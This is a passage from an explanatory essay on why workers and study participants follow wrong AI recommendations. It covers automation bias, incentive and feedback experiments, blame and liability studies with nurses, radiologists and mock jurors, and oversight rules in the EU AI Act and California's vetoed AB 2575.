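Algorithm aversion also suggests a test. A worker who follows an AI because she thinks it is skilled should follow it less after seeing it make a fourth obvious mistake, such as calling a picture of a bicycle a boat, than after the first. Salomons' card players became less willing to follow the robots after the robots had misled them. The influence of official standing should fade more slowly, because the employer's choice of system does not change with each mistake. So if workers kept conforming at the same rate after a series of obvious errors, belief in the AI's skill would be a poor explanation.

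### Saving effort and attention

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and people who use a reliable machine often stop doing it. Researchers call the resulting overreliance automation bias. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by labeling a bicycle as a boat when the machine recommends it.

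Shaw and Nave (2026) report the most detailed recent experiments on this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They describe "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out her own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which she hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking.

The experiments used questions with a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven questions alone, and another 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

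People consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the questions. When its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77 percent) than people working alone (65.3 percent), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

The 79.8 percent figure exaggerates the AI's influence. People working alone got 54.2 percent of the questions wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, so some participants would have given the same answers without it. People who consulted the AI may also have already been less sure. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, from 45.8 percent for people working alone to 31.5 percent on questions where the AI was wrong. If this drop of 14.3 percentage points came entirely from the 52.8 percent of those questions on which people consulted the AI, its wrong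 answers reduced their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

The label "surrender" is also a problem, because Shaw and Nave apply it to anyone who followed a wrong answer, without having observed what people were thinking. It would cover someone who checked the AI's reasoning and missed the flaw, or who saw the flaw but felt awkward about rejecting the answer. Awkwardness is unlikely to be the main cause here, because participants chose whether to ask the AI and nobody had given it any official role. The same results would be much harder to interpret in a workplace, where an AI may have such a role.

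### What time, money and feedback changed

If people follow an AI to save effort, they should follow it more when they are short of time. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per question. On questions without AI, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. But participants followed the AI's wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent).

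This counts somewhat against the effort explanation, although typing a question to a chatbot and reading its reply also takes time. The time limit did make it harder to correct the AI. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7 percent of the time across all three experiments, but only 6.2 percent under the time limit.

The third experiment gave 238 participants a reason to be careful. They earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and after each answer they learned right away whether it was right. The other 212 participants received no bonus or feedback.

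| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the AI's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly with no AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only questions on which people consulted the AI. With the bonus and feedback, people rejected more of its wrong answers and fewer of its correct ones, so they were not simply becoming suspicious of it. Their accuracy without the AI also rose, which suggests that they were thinking harder. But they still followed most of the wrong answers they received.

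The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Money gives people a reason to make an effort, while feedback shows them that the AI makes mistakes, which should weaken their belief in its skill. Differences between participants suggest that both explanations are partly true. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as the belief explanation predicts, and people who enjoy demanding thinking were less likely to, as the effort explanation predicts.

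Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in a cartoon. The researchers chose an AI that nearly always got these questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in some groups they gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

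In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. The share of correct answers rose from 7 percent without payment to 14 percent with it. Among people who saw no AI advice, the share was 27 percent with or without payment. So payment made some people reject the AI's answer for a correct one, but it did not help people remember films better.

Financial incentives also left most of the problem unsolved. People who saw the AI's advice declined to answer only 7 percent of the time even when a mistake cost them money, compared with 39 percent for people who saw none. Those who saw the advice were therefore wrong on about 79 percent of the questions and lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, while those without it lost less than a cent.

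Many participants seem to have believed the AI. In an earlier experiment in the series, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without access to AI and 75.9 for people who could consult it. Someone who follows an answer only because disagreeing is uncomfortable should privately have little confidence in it. Asking workers how likely their label is to be right, and paying them for an accurate estimate, would help show whether they followed the AI out of discomfort or because they believed it.

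Payment does not always make people rely on AI less. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, described in the overview mentioned above, people estimated the prices of Airbnb rentals. Participants paid for performance relied more on an algorithm's advice and did no worse as a result. Few people can judge a rental price by eye, so those who want to be accurate have good reason to take advice. Payment should reduce reliance when people can see the right answer for themselves, as they can in a photograph of a bicycle.

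### Answering before seeing the advice

Some systems could make people think first by hiding the recommendation until they have given their own answer. This should help if people follow bad advice because they don't look at the picture they are labeling, since a worker who has to answer first must either look at it or guess.

Logg and colleagues, Bogert and colleagues, Almog, and the researchers who tested panels of AIs all had people answer before seeing any advice. People still changed many of their answers, so thinking first does not make them immune to advice. But none of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so they cannot show how much answering first helps.

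Making people ask for advice is a weaker way to encourage thinking, and it seems to achieve little. Participants in the film experiments answered correctly 11 percent of the time when they had to request the AI's answer and 7 percent of the time when it appeared automatically, in both cases without payment. These figures come from separate experiments, so even this small difference may not be due to having to ask. Participants who had to ask did so for more than five of the six questions.

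If answering first reduced conformity, that would not prove that people had followed the advice to save effort, because recording an answer also commits them to it. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck to judgments written on paper more than to ones they could erase, although they had to form a judgment first in both cases.

Researchers could separate the effects of thinking and commitment by comparing three groups of image labelers. The first would see the picture and the AI's suggestion together. The second would see the picture alone for five seconds before the suggestion appeared. The third would have the same delay but would have to enter a label during it. If the delay alone worked as well as entering a label, the benefit would probably come from thinking about the picture first. If only entering a label helped, the benefit would more likely come from commitment.

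A thinking-first design is also useful for studying normative pressure. If workers enter "bicycle" and then change it to "boat", inattention cannot explain the change, because they had already noticed the bicycle. They may, however, have come to doubt their understanding of the task.

### Letting the machine take the blame

The warehouse employee may enter the scanner's count of 50 to protect herself from blame, even if she would feel comfortable disagreeing with the scanner. If 50 is wrong, she can say that the scanner was wrong, but if she enters 48 and is wrong, she has made a mistake and overruled the official count. Unlike normative pressure, the fear of blame concerns only what happens if she is wrong.

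A small calculation shows when this motive could make someone follow advice she thinks is bad. Let p be the probability that her own answer is right, and suppose that either she or the machine must be right. She expects less blame from following the machine if

(1 − p) × blame for wrongly rejecting it > p × blame for wrongly following it

If she is 95 percent sure of her count, fear of blame will make her follow the scanner only if she expects more than 19 times as much blame for wrongly rejecting it as for wrongly following it (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If she is 99.5 percent sure, she must expect more than 199 times as much. Fear of blame can therefore easily sway people who have some doubt. It is a weaker explanation for why people follow obviously wrong advice, unless they think following the machine will spare them all blame.

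There is little direct evidence that people follow AI to avoid blame, and some findings suggest otherwise. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human, so an algorithm may be a poor excuse. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which people relied less on automated aids when they were accountable for accuracy. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla likewise expected managers to analyze information more critically when they had to justify their judgment to an evaluator.

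Accountability for accuracy is different from accountability for following the rules. An employee has a reason to check a scanner's count if she expects her manager to ask whether the count she reported was right, but a reason to copy it if she expects to be asked why she didn't use it. An experiment on blame would need to vary which question people expect while keeping the advice, the task and the pay the same.

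### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ on which change to the task should reduce conformity most, and on what people privately think of their wrong answers.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce conformity most | What the person privately thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Normative pressure | Letting her answer in private | The answer is wrong |
| Belief in the machine's skill | Making the task easier | The answer is probably right |
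| Saving effort | Paying for accuracy and allowing more time | She has not worked it out |
| Avoiding blame | Holding her responsible for errors she accepts | The answer may be wrong, but it is safer |

Having workers answer privately is the best test of normative pressure, but it can also remove blame, since nobody can trace a wrong answer to the worker who gave it. Researchers could separate the two by telling workers that a supervisor will see every mistake but never what the AI suggested. Workers would then still be responsible for errors, but nobody would know whether they had disagreed with the AI. Venerina found almost no difference between spoken and written answers when the advice came from an AI, which favors belief in the advice over pressure as the explanation.

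Liel and Zalmanson found that workers conformed less when their decisions had a high real-life impact. This finding fits several rows of the table. The workers may have taken more care, been more willing to put up with discomfort, or feared blame for letting a harmful mistake through.

Suppose a worker notices that a suggestion is wrong with probability n, and that when she notices, she rejects it with probability r. If she accepts every suggestion she has not noticed is wrong, then

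share of wrong suggestions followed = 1 − n × r

If a person notices a wrong suggestion with probability n and rejects the ones she notices with probability r, and both are 0.9, she follows 1 − 0.81 = 19 percent of wrong suggestions. If she follows only 10 percent when the stakes rise, she may have started noticing every mistake, which raises n to 1 and leaves r at 0.9. Or she may have started rejecting every mistake she notices, which raises r to 1 and leaves n at 0.9. Both changes produce the same result, but only the second involves her willingness to disagree.

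The formula also shows how different causes can affect the same person. At the start of a shift, a worker may accept a suggestion because the AI has usually been right. Two hours later, she may accept another because she is tired and barely looks at it. Then she may notice a mistake but let it pass because her supervisor has just praised the system.

One cause can also strengthen another. A worker who dreads contradicting the AI has a reason not to look closely, since she can't feel uncomfortable about a mistake she hasn't noticed. She would look at the picture for less time and truthfully report no discomfort. A researcher would conclude that she was saving effort, although she was avoiding a disagreement.

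## Rejecting a recommendation at work

In most laboratory experiments, people can reject an AI's advice by clicking on a different answer. At work, an employee may need a supervisor's consent and a written reason, and the disagreement may stay on file for years. Organizations often have good reasons for such rules, but under them an employee who might have felt only vaguely uneasy about contradicting software can foresee specific consequences, such as a delay, a reprimand or a lawsuit.

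If rejecting a recommendation has bad consequences for staff under a workplace rule, they can reasonably take the rule as a sign that their employer disapproves of doing so, although fear of those consequences is not itself normative pressure.

### A nurse and a sepsis alert

Many American hospitals use software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert for a patient with leukemia. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not taken the leukemia into account. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol once the software flagged a patient. Beebe could override the alert only with a physician's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarizes her account,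 which first appeared in The Wall Street Journal.

A nurse in this position can follow the alert and start the protocol without asking permission or explaining why. To reject the alert, she has to find a physician, interrupt them and explain her reasoning. If the hospital logs the exchange, its records will show a warning and the name of the person who rejected it.

Her two possible mistakes also differ in how harmful and how noticeable they are. If she follows a false alert, the patient has some unnecessary tests or treatment, and few people will notice. But if she overrides a correct one, the patient may become seriously ill, and an investigator will find the ignored warning within minutes.

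The physician's approval serves a purpose, because nurses can be wrong and untreated sepsis can kill quickly. But the procedure guards only against wrongly rejecting an alert, since nobody has to approve a decision to follow a false one.

Sometimes the pressure comes openly from a colleague. Scientific American describes how the charge nurse on Adam Hart's shift told Hart, also a nurse, to give a patient intravenous fluids because of a sepsis alert. Hart had noticed that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys weren't working well enough, and he warned that the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

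Neither nurse thought the software's judgment was better than their own, so belief in its skill cannot explain the pressure on them. Two cases cannot show how often nurses give in, but Hart's shows that a nurse with a strong medical reason can refuse. He had to defy a colleague in charge, however, and was lucky that a physician was within earshot.

An override procedure can also fail because nobody has the power to use it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for someone who can override her hospital's AI scheduling system. She finds no one and works a shift she had asked not to work. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

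Employers can discourage overrides without banning them by setting a target for how closely staff must follow the software overall. In 2023, patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They allege that the company told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length and disciplined or fired those who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would leave a margin of less than five hours. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed.

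### Child-welfare staff who rejected wrong scores

Employees sometimes reject software recommendations even when they need permission to do so. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Staff then needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

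The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong data, including zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with the scores they should have seen. Because staff had not known about the fault, the comparison was close to a natural experiment on wrong recommendations.

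Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases labeled mandatory, so they rejected the label about a third of the time. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that were labeled mandatory only because the score was wrong.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but only 15 percent of the others, so the staff's suspicions were often justified.

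Staff took the tool's scores into account but did not always follow them. Before the tool arrived, they had investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Staff heard the call themselves, could look up the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county also did not expect them to follow the score every time, because the score covered only part of the decision. Liel and Zalmanson's crowd workers could also see the right answer for themselves, but had no assurance that their employer wanted them to use it.

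The study does not show that the approval rule was harmless. Every mandatory case required approval, so nobody knows how many more labels staff would have rejected without it. Staff still investigated most of the wrongly labeled cases. Some probably warranted investigation, but in others a worker may have decided that persuading a supervisor was not worth the trouble. Staff who started after 2016 might also be less willing to trust their own reading of a family's records.

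### When the disagreement stays on file

If a hospital keeps an AI's result in a patient's file, anyone who reads the file later can see that a doctor disagreed with it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether this makes radiologists more likely to agree with the AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI the first time. In the other three sessions, they saw results they thought came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. The radiologists believed that the results from two of these sessions would stay on file and that the researchers would delete those from the third.

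The analysis covers five radiologists, excluding one who guessed what the study was about. On the eight X-rays that the AI wrongly marked as abnormal, they ordered needless scans 51.4 percent of the time without AI, 80.5 percent when they thought the AI's results would be deleted, and 86.0 percent when they thought the results would be kept.

The possibility that someone would later see the disagreement therefore seems to have increased conformity only slightly. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays each make 40 decisions, so the gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. Most of the AI's influence remained even when the radiologists expected its results to disappear. They may have trusted the AI, or still felt uneasy about contradicting it in front of the experimenter, who read each result aloud.

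On the four X-rays that the AI wrongly called normal, the radiologists missed cancers 2.7 percent of the time without AI. With AI, they missed them 26.7 percent of the time when they expected deletion and 33.0 percent when they did not. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

The experiment probably understates the effect of a permanent record, because these radiologists knew that no patient would sue them. In a recent survey, 65 percent of hospital nursing professionals reported that their behavior was being tracked (Diaz, 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). Such tracking doesn't necessarily include counting how often nurses override recommendations, but a nurse who feels watched may assume that it does.

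### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

A radiologist who contradicts an AI and misses something may have to defend the decision in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two patients whose radiologists had missed an abnormality. Some participants read nothing about AI, some read that an AI had also missed the abnormality, and others read that an AI had found it.

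In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75 percent did when the AI had found it. So disagreeing with the AI hurt the radiologist far more than agreeing with it helped.

Jurors have a sensible reason to be harsher here, since the AI's finding suggests that the bleeding was visible and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But they also know the outcome, and they never judge the many cases in which a radiologist rightly ignored a false alarm, because those patients have no grounds to sue.

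A radiologist who wanted only to avoid lawsuits over missed bleeding would therefore order another scan whenever the AI flagged a bleed, even if she was sure it was wrong. She would also order one if she saw a bleed that the AI had not flagged, so the legal risk does not push her to agree with the AI in general. Fear of liability can explain why doctors accept false alarms, but not why they would accept an AI's finding that nothing is wrong.

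Participants became more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned that the AI made mistakes. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein said that people also sympathize more with radiologists who contradict an AI once they know it is imperfect.

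*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines how people judge a doctor's choice of treatment, which is different from judging a missed diagnosis. It repeats and extends an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a doctor who consulted the hospital's usual AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

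Tacconelli and colleagues compare doctors who accepted the advice with doctors who rejected it. Arranging their averages by the dose the patient received makes the AI's role clearer, because the treatment is then the same within each row of the table.

| Who judged | Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
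| American public | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among the American public, the AI's agreement made the doctor seem 0.42 points more reasonable, whichever dose the patient had received. German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The AI's agreement made a detectable difference among German doctors only when the dose was nonstandard, and among the German public only when it was standard.

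An AI's agreement can thus give a doctor some protection, but the effect was modest. Even when a doctor gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice, the average rating was above the middle of the scale in all three groups.

These studies measure how other people assign blame, not whether doctors change their decisions to avoid it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both the X-ray experiment and the mock-juror research, believes doctors do change their decisions for this reason. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he said. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* also cites research suggesting that algorithmic recommendations protect judges from blame when they make visible mistakes. But a doctor who has never read about mock jurors may have a different idea of what a court would hold against her.

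### Pressure for and against the machine

*Would I regret being different?* found that people at work can also regret having used AI. In its story, a new employee at a consulting firm saw that a manager or colleagues usually asked either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help with reports. The employee then did the same or the opposite, and the client complained about the result.

Among the 245 participants, going against the norm added about 0.25 points of regret on the five-point scale, and using AI added 0.89. Whether the norm came from a manager or from colleagues made no detectable difference, although the story may not have made the manager's higher rank very noticeable.

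Nearly all the extra regret about breaking a norm came from cases where the employee used AI when others usually asked the analyst. Regret averaged 4.32 in those cases, compared with 3.90 when others usually used AI too. When the employee asked the analyst, regret hardly depended on what others did, averaging 3.25 if they usually used AI and 3.19 if they usually asked the analyst.

This counts against the idea that widespread use of AI is enough to make people uncomfortable about going without it. However, asking a senior colleague for help is a respectable alternative, and differs from telling a manager that the official system is wrong. The employee could also blame the analyst, as participants often did when the employee had asked the analyst while others used AI. Regret after a client complains also differs from discomfort before a decision.

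Almog's field experiment found pressure against AI in actual decisions, since freelancers took less AI advice when an evaluator could see them taking it. Almog also offers a simple model in which the pressure can run either way. Let κ be the AI's accuracy and p a worker's confidence in her first answer before she sees the advice. If she cares only about accuracy, she should switch to the AI's answer when p is below κ. If the evaluator can see her switching, the cutoff becomes

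cutoff = κ − λ

where λ is the penalty she expects for relying on the AI, measured in lost accuracy. The AI in the experiment was right 85 percent of the time. If λ is 0.10, she switches only when she is less than 75 percent sure, and she rejects some advice that would have helped her. If she expects a reward for following the AI instead, λ is negative. At −0.10 she gives up her own answer even when she is 94 percent sure of it. Her accuracy falls in both cases.

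The video-call experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* shows how much the penalty can reduce accuracy, which fell by 2.7 percentage points when AI use fell by 4.5. For this to happen, the answers people kept instead of the AI's must have been right only about 25 percent of the time (0.85 − 2.7/4.5 = 0.25). The effect was concentrated among participants who were not white, and white participants showed no response, but this comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

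So whether people feel pressure to follow the machine depends on what they expect their evaluator to value. A doctor may feel pressure from colleagues to reject the software and, at the same time, pressure from a potential jury to follow it. Almog cites a study in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills, while mock jurors blamed radiologists for ignoring an AI that was right.

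### What the law asks of overseers

Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop an automated system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware that people tend to rely on them too much, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

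Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's parliament and member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses people who trust a machine too much but does not mention people who know the machine is wrong and are afraid to object. A system with a working override button could satisfy the article's wording even if employees expected to get in trouble for using it. The "authority" and "support" in Article 26 might cover this problem, but the Act does not specify what an employer must do when an override turns out badly.

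California's legislature tried to address this with a bill, AB 2575. Its author, Assembly member Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly that health workers were in a "double bind" because they risked blame if they followed an AI that was wrong and retaliation if they overrode it. The California State Assembly's analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), explains that the bill would have required hospitals and clinics to tell staff they could override clinical software when their judgment called for it. The nurses' union National Nurses United said the bill would protect the right to do so without fear of retaliation.

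The bill also covered workers who failed to override a recommendation. Suppose a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient sues. The hospital might argue that it is no longer responsible because the nurse should have caught the mistake. AB 2575 would have barred that defense, according to a bill digest published by CalMatters. This would have discouraged hospitals from using an employee's right to override to shift the blame to her.

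Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac published by Nonalgorithmic, reports that his main objection was that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to settle questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. His veto message did not discuss the part about liability. Hospitals also objected that the bill would have prohibited them from taking action against a worker over an override even when a patient came to harm, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. A rule that broad could protect nurses who override a recommendation carelessly.

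Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also signed bills limiting how employers can use AI to fire or monitor workers. California's clinicians therefore have stronger legal backing for their own judgment, but not the protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have given them.

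A right to override recommendations helps people who can use it without much risk. Kentucky's judges freely rejected their risk-assessment tool's recommendations because the decision was theirs and no supervisor had to approve it. A nurse who needs a physician's approval and fears discipline has a much weaker right, and it may even leave her worse off. Nobody could reasonably blame her for following the software if she had no power to reject its recommendations, but if she has that power and is afraid to use it, the hospital can say that a human checked every decision.

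### Changing the procedure

Employers can change the procedure without a new law, for example by having staff record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people adopted algorithmic advice significantly more often if they received it before forming their own view. This supports judging first more directly than the thinking-first experiments discussed earlier, but it does not show whether people became better at rejecting bad advice in particular.

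Making a judgment before seeing the AI's may also reduce blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, again about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain that an AI had found. Nearly 75 percent of participants said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

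The second radiologist read the scan twice, so participants may have been rewarding the extra effort rather than the order. Two readings also take more time. The experiment did not test whether radiologists who read a scan first become more willing to reject a false alarm, although lower legal risk should make doing so easier. Almog's results suggest a drawback to reading first, since workers who had committed to an answer sometimes kept it to avoid looking unsure.

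Employers could also ask for the same justification whether an employee accepts or rejects a recommendation. Suppose a hospital's software issues 100 sepsis alerts, of which 30 are false. A nurse overrides 10 of them, 8 correctly and 2 wrongly, and follows the other 90, including 22 false ones. If the hospital reviews only overrides, it will find her 2 mistakes and conclude that overriding is dangerous, but it will miss the 22 patients who received needless tests or treatment. Reviewing a random sample of all 100 decisions would reveal both kinds of mistake.

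The case for making staff justify acceptances as well as rejections is only an inference from how one-sided procedures work. None of the experiments described here tested equal justification on people who could see that a recommendation was wrong. Requiring a written reason for every decision could backfire, as busy staff might paste in the same sentence each time. Reviewing a sample of decisions would avoid most of the paperwork, and it would make accepting a recommendation without examining it as risky as rejecting one without explanation.

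Protections for workers who dissent are also mostly untested. Asch's students made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately, so removing the social penalty for disagreeing should help, but a nurse cannot override an alert in secret. A promise from management may not be enough either. Almog's freelancers faced pressure in the opposite direction, and reassurance did not relieve it, which suggests people do not easily believe promises about how others will judge them.

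Training and visible support from managers look more promising. In a study of child-protection workers by Grimon and Mills, also cited in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, people and an AI tool made better decisions together. Managers encouraged staff to consult the tool in team meetings. Staff also learned that the algorithm used information about a family's background but not the details of the latest call, which gave them a legitimate reason to depart from its advice. A worker can point out that the tool lacks those details without implying that the county chose bad software. The researchers did not test this part of the program separately, so its effect on dissent is a plausible guess.

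Two smaller changes have been tested directly, though only with Bernstein's five radiologists. The radiologists ordered slightly fewer needless scans when they were told that the AI's results would be deleted. Using boxes to mark areas the AI flagged as suspicious reduced the share of cancers they missed when the AI was wrong from 33.0 to 20.7 percent. The boxes appeared only on X-rays that the AI labeled abnormal, so Bernstein and colleagues think they saved the radiologists effort that they could spend on the X-rays without boxes. If so, the boxes address inattention more than discomfort.

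A hospital that deletes its AI's recommendations cannot find out how often the software is wrong. It could instead keep them for checking the software and bar managers from using them to rank or discipline individual staff. Lawyers might still obtain the records in a lawsuit, so jurors would also need to know the AI's error rate.
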